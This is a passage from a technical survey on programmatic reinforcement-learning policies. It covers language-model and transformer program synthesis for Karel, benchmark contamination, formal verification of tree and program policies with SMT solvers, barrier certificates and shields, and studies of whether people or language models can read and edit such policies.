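The short time limit favors the search, which led early and then slowed down. The language also favors the search, because it is small and unfamiliar to the agent. Gumin and colleagues mention that Weng let a coding agent write controllers in Python and reported scores competitive with PPO's.

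### Training a transformer on Karel programs

Instead of using a general-purpose language model, *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies* trains a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to write only Karel programs. It treats writing a program as a separate reinforcement-learning problem. The state is the unfinished program, each action uses a grammar rule to replace one placeholder, and the only reward is the return of the finished program.

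The network is a decision transformer, which learns from existing records rather than by trial and error. It predicts the next action given the state and the return that followed. The records come from the 50,000 random programs made for LEAPS. The network can then write new programs, with invalid rules blocked at each step.

| Task | LEAPS: return | Programs tried | Transformer: return | Programs tried |
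|---|---|---|---|---|
| CleanHouse | 0.16 | 3,627 | 0.23 | 59 |
| FourCorner | 0.35 | 9,872 | 0.35 | 55 |
| Harvester | 0.61 | 11,708 | 0.66 | 28 |
| Maze | 0.97 | 295 | 1.0 | 63 |
| StairClimber | 0.74 | 298 | 1.1 | 49 |
| TopOff | 0.80 | 30,278 | 0.66 | 63 |

The maximum return is 1.1. The decision transformer tries far fewer programs than LEAPS, but the counts leave out the training set of 50,000 programs. Both methods need that set, but only the transformer needs the programs' returns on the task. Somebody presumably had to run all 50,000 on each task first, which would be more runs than LEAPS used on any task. The paper gives no spread for the transformer, and LEAPS's returns vary by up to 0.49 between runs, so most of the differences in return are weak evidence that either method is better. The comparison omits hill climbing, which solves all six tasks.

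### Whether the models had seen the tasks

A large language model's training data may include the benchmark tasks or their solutions. The model would then recall its first program from that data, and the results would be little evidence of how well it performs on new tasks.

To argue that GPT-4 wasn't recalling solutions from its training data, the LLM-GS researchers point out that this data ended in December 2023 and the first perfect programs for the Karel-Hard tasks appeared in 2024. But solutions to some of the six easier tasks had been in print since 2021. The researchers also asked GPT-4 to list all ten tasks, and only its maze resembled a real one, but a model can fail to list tasks and still reproduce code for them. Their best evidence is that LLM-GS beat hill climbing on two tasks they invented: PathFollow, in which the robot collects markers along a jagged line without straying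 from it, and WallAvoider, in which it puts a marker on every square that isn't next to a wall.

Moraes and colleagues argue that a model that had memorized the solutions would have written better programs. That rules out recall of whole solutions, but InnateCoder only needs pieces of programs, and Karel is a teaching language whose standard loops are surely in the training data. They add that no MicroRTS programs were online before Llama 3.1's training cutoff, which they date to December 2021, though that seems early for a model released in 2024. Possible recall doesn't matter to someone who just wants a good Karel policy, but it makes it harder to predict how much InnateCoder would help in a domain that nobody has written about.

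### Whether a hand-made language is still needed

If a model can write Python, a designer might skip the DSL. Bosio and colleagues do so, arguing that DSLs take careful design and limit what programs can express. For example, Gumin and colleagues' language contains a single number, 2.5, so no policy in it can have a finely tuned threshold, and they found no efficient way to add numerical tuning. Karel has no variables, so a Karel program can't keep a list of the squares it has visited.

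Language models make mistakes when they write in an unfamiliar DSL, but this is a weaker reason to give up the DSL. LLM-GS largely avoids the problem by having the model write a restricted Python that converts to the DSL, and the same approach could work for any DSL with a similar counterpart in Python.

Restricting programs to a DSL makes the search manageable. Gumin and colleagues could search every short policy because their language has so few operations, and InnateCoder can swap pieces of programs because the grammar specifies where each piece can go. None of these studies ran the same model on the same tasks with and without a DSL, so nobody knows how much the restriction lowers return when a language model writes the programs.

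A DSL also excludes code that would be hard to check. Bosio and colleagues' quadruped program, for example, ends by adding normally distributed noise to all 12 of its outputs. This noise has no upper limit, so nobody could prove a fixed bound on what the program sends to the joints. A designer who wants such a proof can leave random numbers out of the language.

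## Proving properties of the finished policy

A policy can succeed in every test run and still fail from a starting position that nobody tried. A proof rules out such failures for every starting position in a stated range. Its value depends on which property it establishes and how closely its equations match the real system.

### Asking a solver for a counterexample

The usual tool is an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, which NDPS also used to fit constants. It either finds values that satisfy a list of constraints or reports that none exist. To prove a property, researchers write constraints that describe the program, the environment's response to its actions, and the opposite of the property. Any values the solver finds are a counterexample, a situation in which the property fails. If none exist, the property holds in every situation that the constraints describe.

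Take the DiPRL program for cart-pole, which pushes left whenever

−0.16 − 0.31x − 2.1v − 6.6θ − 2.3ω > 0.

Suppose an engineer wants to know whether it always pushes left when the cart is at rest in the centre and the pole is leaning and turning to the left. This question concerns only the choice of action, so the constraints can leave out the physics:

- x = 0 and v = 0 (the cart is at rest in the centre);
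- θ < 0 and ω < 0 (the pole is leaning and turning left);
- −0.16 − 0.31x − 2.1v − 6.6θ − 2.3ω ≤ 0 (the program pushes right).

The solver might return θ = −0.01 and ω = −0.01. The sum is then −0.16 + 0.066 + 0.023 = −0.071, so the program pushes right and the claim is false. If the engineer limits the claim to leans of at least 0.03 radians, the sum is always above −0.16 + 0.198 = 0.038. No values satisfy the constraints, which proves the narrower claim for infinitely many states.

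For a program with several if-statements, the solver assigns true or false to each condition and checks whether the arithmetic for that combination has a solution. If it doesn't, the solver identifies which assignments conflict and never tries them together again. When every constraint is linear, this process always reaches an answer, though it can take a very long time. Sines and exponentials remove that guarantee, so researchers often replace the physics with a simpler approximation.

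### Range and smoothness of a racing program

Verma and colleagues proved two properties of their acceleration program for Aalborg without a model of the car. The first is that the output stays between −54.53 and 53.03 as long as RPM is between 0 and 1 and TrackPos is between −1 and 1.

This range is correct but wider than necessary. A hand calculation, which is not in the paper, gives the exact extremes for a program that sums the last five readings:

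| | Highest output | Lowest output |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Latest RPM reading | 0 | 1 |
| Reading before it | 1 | 0 |
| Three earlier readings | 0 | 1 |
| Proportional term | 3.97 × 0.44 = 1.75 | 3.97 × (−0.60) = −2.38 |
| Integral term | 0.01 × 1.2 = 0.01 | 0.01 × (−2.0) = −0.02 |
| Derivative term | 48.79 | −48.79 |
| Output | 50.55 | −51.19 |

Both extremes occur only if the engine goes between zero and full speed in a single step. Verma and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds aren't very useful in TORCS, since the simulator clips the action anyway, but argue that they could be critical elsewhere.

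The other property is smoothness. If the changes between consecutive RPM readings add up to less than 0.006 over the last six steps, the acceleration changes by less than 0.49 from one step to the next. The same kind of hand calculation gives a largest possible change of about 0.48. Switching between the two targets contributes 0.16, and the derivative term contributes almost all of the rest. A limit of 0.49 is a lenient standard for smoothness, because the program's whole output is only about 0.16 when the engine runs steadily at 0.40. For a steering program, the corresponding limit is 0.11 if the changes in TrackPos add up to less than 0.006.

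### Robustness of a tree

A noisy sensor can report a value slightly different from the true one. Bastani and colleagues therefore measured how far a state's inputs can change before the tree chooses another action. Imagine a robot that chases a ball, where d is the distance to the ball and v is the ball's speed:

```
if d <= 2 then stop
else if v <= 3 then walk
else run
```

At d = 1 and v = 6 the robot stops. It would run if d rose by just over 1. It would walk if d rose by just over 1 and v also fell by 3. Taking the largest change in any single input as the distance, the region for running is 1 away and the region for walking is 3 away. The robustness of the state is the minimum of these distances, 1, so no error smaller than that can change the action. (The formula in the VIPER paper asks for the maximum distance to a region, evidently a misprint, since that distance would have no limit.)

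Calculating a tree's robustness at a given state requires solving one small linear program for each leaf whose action differs from the one the tree chooses there. For VIPER's 769-node Pong tree, this took just under 2.9 seconds at each of five random states, and the robustness ranged from 0.5 to 2.8. DAgger needed a 7,967-node tree to reach the same score, and the calculation for that tree took 36 to 40 seconds per state.

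Robustness at five states doesn't imply robustness at others, and a robust action can still be a bad one. For example, a tree that always moves the paddle up is perfectly robust. Bastani and colleagues chose robustness mainly because it doesn't require a model of the environment, which they lacked for Atari Pong.

### A counterexample in toy Pong

To prove that a policy wins, they wrote their own version of Pong, in which a wall replaces the opponent. The screen is 30 units wide and 20 high, with a paddle 8 units wide at the bottom. The ball bounces off the walls and the paddle without losing speed, and its vertical speed is between 1 and 2 units per step. The game ends if the ball reaches the bottom and misses the paddle.

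Test games last 250 steps, but Bastani and colleagues wanted to prove that the tree never loses, however long it plays. A solver can't check infinitely many steps, so they proved that if the ball starts in the upper half of the screen, it returns there within 40 steps, the time the slowest ball needs to go down 20 units and back. The same result then applies again after each return. A condition that holds at the start and continues to hold in this way is called an invariant.

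Within each region of states, the tree's action and the movement of the ball and paddle are linear functions of the current state. The solver, Z3, therefore received up to 40 copies of these linear rules, one for each step, along with the claim that the ball does not come back.

Z3 found a counterexample, even though the tree had played perfectly in testing. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle moves back and forth and may miss it. Bastani and colleagues traced this to a region where the tree's action was clearly poor. They added a test at the top of the tree that chooses a safer action there. Lengthening the paddle from 8 to 9 units also worked, but that makes the game easier instead of improving the policy. After either repair, Z3 proved in under five seconds that no counterexamples remained.

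The original network didn't lose from the position that Z3 found. Bastani and colleagues had no way of knowing whether it loses from others.

The proof matches the game exactly because the rules of toy Pong are linear within each region. It doesn't cover balls whose vertical speed is outside the stated range.

### Safety and stability in cart-pole

Cart-pole's equations of motion contain sines and cosines, so the proofs about it rely on approximations. Bastani and colleagues wanted to show that their three-node tree, which moves the cart to the right, never lets the pole lean beyond a set limit. They replaced the equations with a linear formula, which is accurate while the pole is nearly upright, and allowed all four starting values to be anywhere from −0.05 to 0.05. Z3 proved the claim in 1.5 seconds, but only for the first ten steps of an episode that can last 200. The proof also does not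 bound the error of the linear formula.

They also examined stability, which means that the system returns to its goal after a small disturbance. The standard proof uses a Lyapunov function V, which is zero at the goal, positive everywhere else nearby, and always decreasing as the system moves. For a marble rolling in a bowl with friction, V can be the marble's kinetic plus potential energy, measured relative to rest at the bottom.

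For example, suppose x drifts away from zero at a rate of x + x³ and the policy pushes back with −2x. The rate of change is then −x + x³. If V = x², V changes at a rate of

2x(−x + x³) = −2x²(1 − x²),

which is negative for every x between −1 and 1 except zero. From anywhere in that range, x returns to zero. From 1.5 it grows at a rate of 1.875 and never comes back. The range from which the system returns is called its region of attraction.

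When the dynamics are polynomial, sum-of-squares optimization can find V automatically. A polynomial written as a sum of squares can't be negative, and a solver can search for such forms efficiently.

The cart-pole tree earned the full 200 points, but neither it nor the network it was copied from was stable. The reward only requires the pole to stay up, and a policy that must push left or right at every step can't let the cart come to rest. Bastani and colleagues therefore extracted a new tree from a different teacher, a controller that calculates its pushes from a model of the physics. The new tree has a single test, with a linear formula in each leaf.

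The solver found a Lyapunov function for the policy in 3.9 seconds. The region of attraction includes every state in which all four readings are within 0.03 of zero. For the pole, that means a lean of up to 1.7 degrees, compared with the 12-degree limit at which Gymnasium ends an episode. A method that checks the states piece by piece ran for more than ten minutes and covered 10⁻¹⁵ of the same volume.

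The result holds for a polynomial approximation of the physics, again without a bound on the approximation's error. The general method also has a gap. Bastani and colleagues calculate V for the formula in one leaf and take the part of its region of attraction that lies inside that leaf, but a path that starts there could cross into the other leaf before it reaches the goal. Choosing a level of V whose region fits entirely inside the leaf would prevent this.

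### Comparison with neural-network verifiers

Bastani and colleagues compared their robustness calculation with Reluplex, then a leading tool for verifying neural networks. The Pong teacher took images as input, so they trained a separate network on the seven symbolic inputs and tested it at the same five states. Reluplex took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds on four of them and timed out after an hour on the fifth. It located the nearest change of action only to within 0.1, whereas the tree's result was accurate to 0.00001.

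Verma and colleagues didn't try to verify their racing network, which has three layers of 600 nodes. Reluplex's own tests used networks with up to 300 nodes per layer.

These timings are from 2018, and network verifiers have since had an annual competition. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that eight teams took part that year, with 16 regular and nine extended benchmarks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) summarize the next round, which again compared tools on speed and scalability, in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. But the competition compares network verifiers only with one another, not with methods for trees. It is an open question whether a tree would still be faster to verify on VIPER's five states, and by how much.

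Trees still have an advantage because they can have far fewer cases to check. Many networks use units that return their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, so each unit acts like an if-statement. A network with 128 such units has up to 2¹²⁸ combinations of branches, while the 769-node tree has one path to each of its 385 leaves. Good verifiers can avoid checking most of the network's combinations, but not always.

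The advantage shrinks when the proof includes the environment. Toy Pong's tree has 16 leaves, so a 40-step run could in principle follow 16⁴⁰ different sequences of leaves. The rules of the game presumably exclude nearly all of these, since Z3 finished in seconds.

Networks are also harder to verify inside an environment. *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (Anderson, Verma and colleagues, 2020) reports that the best tools of the time failed to verify any of the paper's networks within half an hour. In *Verification-guided Programmatic Controller Synthesis* (Wang and Zhu, 2023), two specialized tools still each took more than 100 seconds to calculate which states a system with only two variables could reach under a small two-layer controller. That is fast enough for a single proof, but a training method may need hundreds.

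### Synthesizing a program together with its proof

When a proof fails, somebody has to repair the policy, as Bastani and colleagues did by hand in toy Pong. Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, automate this by searching for a program and its proof together:

1. Fit a simple formula to a trained network, with a heavy penalty for reaching unsafe states. For a pendulum with angle η and angular velocity ω, the result was −12.05η − 5.87ω.
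2. Look for a polynomial E that is positive in every unsafe state, zero or negative in every starting state, and never increases from one step to the next.
3. If there is one, keep the formula and the region where E ≤ 0. A system that starts in that region can never leave it, so it can never become unsafe.
4. If the solver finds no such polynomial, halve the range of starting states around a sample point and try again.
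5. Repeat for any starting states that no region covers yet.

E is called a barrier certificate. Unlike the ten-step proof for cart-pole, it covers an unlimited number of steps. The finished program switches between the formulas according to their regions. For an oscillator with position x and velocity y, it is:

```
if E1(x, y) <= 0 then 0.39*x - 1.41*y
else if E2(x, y) <= 0 then 0.88*x - 2.34*y
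else abort
```

E1 and E2 are polynomials with ten or more terms each, so the conditions are much harder to read than the actions.

If the solver finds no certificate, the program may still be safe, because a polynomial of higher degree might work. On the pendulum, the solver found no proof with degree 2 in two hours, but found one with degree 4 in 23 seconds. Higher degrees require more computation as the number of variables grows. For a platoon of eight cars with 16 variables, a polynomial of degree 4 can have 4,845 terms. The solver took nine minutes to find a proof with degree 4 and found none with degree 8 within two hours. Zhu and colleagues also note that the whole search may never end, since the range of starting states can keep shrinking.

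They use the verified program mostly as a shield for the network. At each step, the shield predicts where the network's action would lead. If the next state is inside the proven region, the network acts, and otherwise the program does. They tested this on 15 tasks with 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps each. The last two columns show the average number of steps until the system settles:

| Task | Failures, network alone | Interventions by the program | Shielded network | Program alone |
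|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 60 | 65 | 44.2 | 58.6 |
| Cart-pole | 47 | 1,799 | 681.3 | 1,912.6 |
| Self-driving | 61 | 236 | 145.9 | 513.6 |
| Eight-car platoon | 40 | 1,080 | 38.5 | 55.4 |

The shield prevented every failure, and predicting the next state increased the running time by 2% to 21%. On all 15 tasks, the program alone took longer to settle than the shielded network, so the program is mainly useful as a guard. The drawback is that a network still makes most of the decisions.

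The proofs apply to a simplified system that moves in steps of 0.01 seconds and uses polynomials in place of functions such as sines. Zhu and colleagues warn that their stepping method can be inaccurate when the dynamics are far from linear.

A more general method searches for the controller and the certificate together. In *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models* (2023), a learner proposes both, and a verifier checks the certificate's conditions over all states.

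### Staying safe during training

Zhu and colleagues build the shield only after the network has been through training, so the network can crash as often as it likes while it learns. REVEL, the method of Anderson and colleagues, has a shield from the start. Its policy is:

```
if every state that f(s) might lead to is in the proven region
then f(s)
else g(s)
```

Here f is a network and g is a verified program that applies different linear formulas in different regions. Training follows PROPEL's loop. The network starts as a copy of g, improves by policy gradient, and then serves as the teacher for a new g. To fit the new program, REVEL splits a region in two and adjusts a linear formula for each half, keeping the constants within a range it has proved safe.

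The proofs use abstract interpretation, which tracks a box containing all the reachable states instead of following each state separately. The box may be larger than necessary. If x is between 0 and 1, for instance, this kind of calculation puts x − x between −1 and 1, although x − x is always 0. But the box never leaves out a reachable state, so if it doesn't overlap the unsafe region, the system can't enter that region.

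Anderson and colleagues tested REVEL on ten control tasks. DDPG and CPO, a method designed for safe exploration, each violated the safety condition on eight of them. On a car-racing task, DDPG averaged 4,956 violations per run and CPO averaged 22. REVEL roughly matched or beat DDPG on seven tasks. It also beat a version with a fixed shield on four, because a fixed shield can be too cautious.

On eight of the ten tasks, REVEL spent an average of 87% of its training time on the shields. On the task where this share was highest, the shields took seven hours and network training took 16 minutes. The guarantee depends on a worst-case model of the environment. Anderson and colleagues wrote this model by hand for each task, and it doesn't change during training. If the real system behaves worse than the model allows, the proof no longer applies. Anderson and colleagues warn that an incorrect model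 or safety condition could give users unwarranted confidence.

### Training a program to be provable

Overestimating the reachable states can also make a proof fail for a program that works. Wang and Zhu trained a program to steer an oscillator around an obstacle and into a small target within 120 steps:

```
if 28.33*x1 + 4.23*x2 + 4.16 >= 0
then 6.79*x1 - 8.56*x2 + 0.35
else 11.01*x1 - 13.50*x2 + 8.71
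```

The policy succeeded in extensive simulations. But the verifier slightly overestimated the set of reachable states at each step, and the errors accumulated until it could no longer determine whether the oscillator always reached the target. A counterexample from such a calculation may be a state that the real system never enters, so adding it to the training data may not help.

Wang and Zhu's method, VEL, therefore trains on the verifier's estimate of the states the system can reach. It measures how far this estimated region extends into the obstacle or beyond the target, and adjusts the program's constants to reduce that distance to zero. The estimate includes the states between control steps, which ordinary training never samples. This training favors programs that behave well and that the verifier can analyze precisely.

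The programs in VEL use the smooth if-statement from π-PRL, which blends the outputs of both branches. The proof applies to programs with this smooth if-statement, so a version with ordinary if-statements would need a new proof.

### Programs with loops

A decision tree has a fixed number of paths, so a solver can consider all of them. It can do the same for a loop with a limited number of iterations by writing out each one. PIRL's fold reads only five values, so it becomes five additions, and Karel's REPEAT runs at most 19 times. But a WHILE loop may run any number of times, so a solver can't list all its paths.

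Proving something about a WHILE loop requires an invariant, as in toy Pong. Take the program that climbs stairs in Karel:

```
WHILE c( noMarkersPresent c) w( turnLeft; move; turnRight; move w)
```

A suitable invariant is "the robot is standing on a step and facing the next one". This is true at the start. Each round of the loop moves the robot up one square and forward one, so the invariant is still true afterwards, as long as there is another step. If the marker is on a step above the robot, the loop must end, because the number of steps left to the marker falls by one each round until it reaches zero. Together these arguments prove that the program works on a staircase of any height. The program fails if there is no marker on the stairs, because the robot reaches the top and the invariant no longer holds.

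A person can find this invariant easily, but has to specify the form a solver searches for, such as the polynomials in a barrier certificate. No form suits every loop, and no algorithm can decide for every program whether its loops end. An algorithm can decide this for a Karel program on one particular grid, because the robot and the markers have only finitely many arrangements. Even so, an 8 × 8 grid with at most one marker per square has 2⁶⁴ arrangements of markers alone.

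The Seeder program from the beam search is harder to verify than the stairs program, because its invariant would have to describe which squares are full after every round. Carvalho and colleagues evaluated it by running it.

In HPRL and HIPO, a neural network chooses which program runs next. Proofs about the individual programs would therefore not prove that the whole policy is safe unless they covered every order in which the network might run the programs.

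## Testing whether people can read the policy

A solver can check only the properties that somebody has written down, so one of the main reasons for wanting a short program is that a person reading it might notice a fault nobody thought of. Few researchers have tested whether people can do this, and neither Verma and colleagues with PIRL nor Hu and colleagues with DiPRL did. According to Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023), in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, researchers usually print a few programs and claim that they are interpretable. Bashir and colleagues argue that writing a policy as a program doesn't guarantee interpretability, because a neural network is also a program, in a language that lets the designer add layers and nodes.

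### What a reader might try to do

A reader might want to

- predict the agent's next action from its observations, which researchers call simulatability;
- find a fault in the policy;
- edit the policy to change its behavior;
- judge whether the policy chooses its actions for good reasons, and so whether to trust it.

Someone who can do one of these can't necessarily do the others. PIRL's and DiPRL's cart-pole programs are both easy to execute by hand, but they treat the cart's position in opposite ways. The better program seems less sensible, so someone who can predict every action of both might still trust the worse one.

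*Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) follows Zachary Lipton in dividing simulatability into two parts, the effort of working out one action and the effort of reading the whole policy. For example, VIPER's 769-node tree for Pong has 384 tests, but a single action depends only on the tests along one path, about nine if the tree is balanced and more if it isn't. A patient person could work through those tests for one frame of the game, but not for a whole rally.

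Reading the whole tree means following 385 paths. Any leaf could contain a fault, and a leaf's action makes sense only together with all the tests above it. Even in the 31-node tree for toy Pong, a solver, rather than a reader, found the bad region near the edge of the screen. Editing is also hard, because a change near the top can affect hundreds of leaves, while correcting one behavior may require changes in dozens of places. A person who can't check the tree can only trust its score, as with a neural network.

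A short program over unnamed inputs, such as `if f3 > 0.2 then 4 else 1`, causes different problems. Anyone who knows the value of f3 can work out the action, but someone looking at the game's screen can't, because they don't know what f3 measures. They also can't tell whether 0.2 is a mistake, how to correct it, or whether the agent has a good reason to react to f3. A wrong name can be worse than none, as in the cheetah program where a language model labeled positions `vel`.

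### Working out a driving policy by hand

The most direct test of simulatability comes from Paleja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control*. They train small decision trees directly by reward, with a short formula for every output in each leaf. One path in their tree for the lunar lander says that if the left leg is off the ground, the horizontal velocity is above −0.07 and the angular velocity is above 0, then

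main engine = 2.1 × angle + 0.2, side engines = 9.8 × angle − 0.5.

At an angle of 0.1, the outputs are 0.41 and 0.48.

The study used driving policies with two outputs, one for acceleration and one for changing lanes. In an online survey, 34 people calculated these outputs for a tree, for the same kind of tree written out as paragraphs, and for a neural network. Their average age was 25, and 19 were women. Paleja and colleagues don't describe the participants' experience with programming or mathematics. Each person worked through three situations per model and got a score out of six for each model.

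People were more accurate with the tree than with the network (p < 0.05). They also finished faster with the tree and the paragraphs than with the network, and rated both as more interpretable on a 13-item questionnaire (p < 0.001 for each). The tree and the paragraphs did not differ significantly, so the diagram itself seems to matter little.

Two other predictions, that practice would help and that a picture of the traffic would help, failed. People were fastest and most accurate on their first attempt. Paleja and colleagues suggest that people got tired, or that the first situations were easier because there were fewer cars on the road. Accuracy was slightly lower with the picture than without it. But each person saw only one of two driving tasks, either with pictures or without, so equal groups would have had only eight or nine people each, too few to rule out a modest benefit from the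 pictures.

The network was presumably very small, because otherwise nobody could have finished the calculations. In Paleja and colleagues' other experiments, the networks for one driving task, a simulated stretch of the I-94 highway, had 46, 862 or 71,426 parameters. A network of the largest size would probably have done much worse in the survey.

The survey didn't test whether the policies drove well, and a simple tree can drive badly. On I-94, a four-leaf tree with one reading per formula attempted 30 unsafe lane changes in ten test episodes. With two readings per formula, it attempted none, though it takes slightly more work to simulate. Paleja and colleagues also note that a steering angle may mean little even to an end user who has calculated it correctly.

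### Editing the programs that LEAPS found

LEAPS searches a learned space of Karel programs. The LEAPS paper asked people to read and improve programs the method had found for TopOff, FourCorner and Harvester. None of these programs earned the full reward. Three edits raised the mean reward by 97.1%, and five edits raised it by 125%.

The participants were non-experts with a basic understanding of programming. Three people are thanked in the paper for taking part, so there were presumably only three. The programs they received must have been worse than LEAPS's average, because perfecting programs with its average scores on these tasks (0.81, 0.45 and 0.45) would have produced an average gain of only 89%.

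The result shows that people can improve weak Karel programs with a few changes, which they could hardly do by adjusting the weights of a network. It doesn't show how much of the improvement came from understanding the program. Hill climbing can also improve Karel programs with random edits, though it usually tries a great many. Comparing people's changes with the best of a few random edits would have helped to show how much understanding contributed. Karel is also an easy case, because its designers made it for beginners and gave its perceptions names like `frontIsClear`.

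### INTERPRETER: decision trees as Python code

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, designed a method for producing policies that people can edit. It is called INTERPRETER and turns a trained network into Python:

1. Remove inputs that never change, such as the horizontal position of a paddle in Pong.
2. For every pair of remaining inputs, add their difference as a new input.
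3. Fit ten trees in succession with DAgger or VIPER's weighted version of it, with a limit on the number of leaves, and keep the best.
4. Rewrite the tree as nested if-statements and merge redundant branches.

The second step lets the tree compare two objects in a single test, for example by measuring how far the ball is above the paddle. These tests are oblique, but their weights are only 1 and −1, so a reader can often understand them as distances. The first step keeps the number of pairs manageable. In Seaquest, a submarine game, it cuts the inputs from 172 to 54, which reduces the possible pairs from 14,706 to 1,431. With 64 nodes, the programs matched or beat their teachers on six of eight Atari games, but they couldn't control two of the four simulated robots.

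Nineteen machine-learning practitioners then rated Pong policies from INTERPRETER and three other methods. NUDGE uses first-order logic, SCoBots uses sets of rules, and INSIGHT uses polynomial equations and has a language model explain them. The practitioners rated how well they could see which inputs mattered, how the policy used each one, and whether it chose the right action for the right reason. INTERPRETER scored highest on all three questions.

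These are opinions, and nobody checked whether the practitioners had understood the policies correctly. Machine learning practitioners also read Python regularly, which may have favored INTERPRETER over logic and equations. Kohler and colleagues call the study limited and want to repeat it with people from outside the field.

They tested editing themselves. In Seaquest, the agent should rescue divers, but the game rewards it for shooting enemies and pays nothing for each diver it collects. They added one line at the top of a 32-node program:

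```
if diver_0.x > 0: return "UP"
```

The share of cases in which the agent saved at least one diver rose from 18.6% to 98.5%. In Pong, one of the program's six tests used the opponent's height instead of the ball's, which works because the two are almost perfectly correlated. Replacing `Enemy.y` with `Ball.y` didn't change the score in the normal game, and it kept the score from dropping when the opponent stood still after returning the ball.

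Retraining a network would have been much more work than either edit. But earlier research had already identified both faults, so the researchers knew what to look for. The examples are good evidence that someone can fix a known fault in a small program, but much weaker evidence that a reader would have found the fault without that research.

A program can copy a simple rule correctly and still be far harder to follow than the rule itself. An expert's policy for growing maize applied 27, 35 and 54 units of fertilizer at 39, 45 and 80 days after planting. INTERPRETER's program copied this policy with 100% accuracy, but its first test is `nitrogen - days_planting < -17.50`, which subtracts a number of days from an amount of nitrogen. An agronomist did confirm that the program relied on sensible inputs.

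### LINT: explaining a program and rebuilding it

Studies with people take time and money, so Bashir and colleagues use language models as readers instead. They call their score LINT, short for LLM-based interpretability, and calculate it like this:

1. The explainer, a language model, receives the program and a description of its programming language. It writes a high-level explanation for someone who doesn't program.
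2. The verifier checks the explanation for programming jargon and requests another if it finds any.
3. The reconstructor receives the explanation and the language description, but not the program, and writes five programs.
4. The score is the behavioral similarity between the original and the closest of the five.

For a set of n programs, LINT is the average

(1/n) Σ B(π, π′),

where π is an original, π′ is its best reconstruction, and B is 1 if they behave identically and 0 if they are as different as possible. The ban on jargon is important because the explainer could otherwise dictate the code line by line. With enough patience, it could dictate the weights of a neural network in the same way.

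Bashir and colleagues first tried ten ordinary C programs, for tasks such as sorting a list. GPT-4, which played all three roles, rebuilt all of them but none of the ten obfuscated programs for the same tasks. The obfuscated programs had all won prizes in a contest for unreadable code.

They then took 20 MicroRTS policies written by a search algorithm and added lines that don't change the policies' behavior. The table compares the originals with their reconstructions. In the last column, lower numbers mean greater similarity.

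| Program that GPT-4 explained | Same action | Same match result | Difference in units and resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.945 | 0.840 | 0.133 |
| With 10 useless lines | 0.866 | 0.705 | 0.272 |
| With 23 useless lines | 0.732 | 0.490 | 0.418 |
| None (another of the 20 policies, chosen at random) | 0.733 | 0.615 | 0.418 |

With 23 useless lines, the explanation was no better than picking another policy at random. Ten human-written Java policies were less affected. Their action score fell from 0.98 to 0.85 after Bashir and colleagues added 71 lines.

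LINT measures whether one language model can describe a program's behavior well enough for another to reproduce it. No people read the programs, so using LINT to judge human understanding assumes that useless code makes a program harder to read. That's plausible, but Bashir and colleagues agree that studies with people should remain the standard.

A language model may also know more or less than the intended reader. It may understand a strategy that would baffle a beginner, or misread a program because the language is new to it. It can also fill gaps with what it knows about the game. Kohler and colleagues raise this concern about language-model explanations in the INTERPRETER paper, and it applies too to the text that Hu and colleagues generate by prompt to explain their scheduling programs. Bashir and colleagues checked for this by asking GPT-4 to write MicroRTS policies from a description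 of the map alone. Those policies matched the originals' results only 42% of the time, so the explanations contributed something.

But the only full MicroRTS example in the paper suggests that not everything in the rebuilt program came from the explanation. The original program trains workers in the direction `Up` and light units in the direction `Left`. The rebuilt program has both directions, although the explanation mentions neither. This could be luck, since LINT keeps the best of five attempts, or the language description may have included similar commands.

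Stronger models could make LINT less useful for telling programs apart. A better explainer might omit the extra lines because they do nothing. The scores of padded programs would then rise towards those of clean ones, even though the padded ones would be no easier for people to read. GPT-4 already gave all ten ordinary C programs a perfect score, so LINT couldn't rank them. Bashir and colleagues tested only GPT-4, so the size of this effect is unknown. Anyone comparing LINT scores should at least use the same model for all of them.

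### Measuring time and size

Kohler and colleagues used no human readers in their 2025 evaluation. They used the time a computer takes to choose an action as a substitute for the effort a person needs to work out one action, and the policy's size in bytes as a substitute for the effort of reading all of it.

Such measurements depend heavily on how the code is written. In the INTERPRETER experiments, trees with 64 tests took 79 microseconds per action as Python programs but 236 in a standard machine-learning library, although the trees were the same. The 2025 method therefore "unfolds" every policy into plain Python that performs one operation at a time. An unfolded linear policy for MountainCar, with position s0 and velocity s1, calculates three scores:

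```
y0 =  0.969*s0 - 30.830*s1 + 0.575
y1 = -0.205*s0 + 22.592*s1 - 0.63
y2 = -0.763*s0 +  8.237*s1 + 0.054
```

The policy takes the action with the highest score. At position −0.5 and velocity 0.01, the scores are −0.22, −0.30 and 0.52, so the car pushes right, the direction it is already rolling.

Kohler and colleagues fitted about 40,000 policies to trained networks, using linear formulas, ordinary trees, oblique trees and small networks. Before unfolding, policies of the same type had nearly the same measured values regardless of how many parameters they had. After unfolding, trees were easier to read than networks by the time measure, but by the size measure a network could be easier to read than a tree with a similar number of parameters.

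Their results on reward vary by task. On the lunar lander, policies could be simplified up to a point without losing reward, and a small network offered the best compromise between simplicity and reward. On Pong, the best compromise was a tree, and the policies that scored worst for interpretability failed to solve the game. Kohler and colleagues suggest that simplicity can help a policy generalize. However, the policies were copied from a large network that could play Pong, so the failures may be due to how they fitted the copies rather than to complexity. On Seaquest, which has 180 inputs in this version, none of the policies solved the game. A readable policy therefore doesn't have to get less reward on a task with few inputs, but the evidence is much less encouraging for tasks with many.

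The case for the two measures is weaker than these results may suggest. Kohler and colleagues validate them against earlier studies in which people found trees easier to understand than equations. The time measure agrees with those studies. When the size measure disagrees, they cite Lipton's argument that a compact network can be easier to read than a deep tree. Since they count both agreement and disagreement as support, the comparison could hardly have counted against the measures. They also found that networks with worse scores took longer to verify, but a solver did the verifying, so this result doesn't measure human effort.

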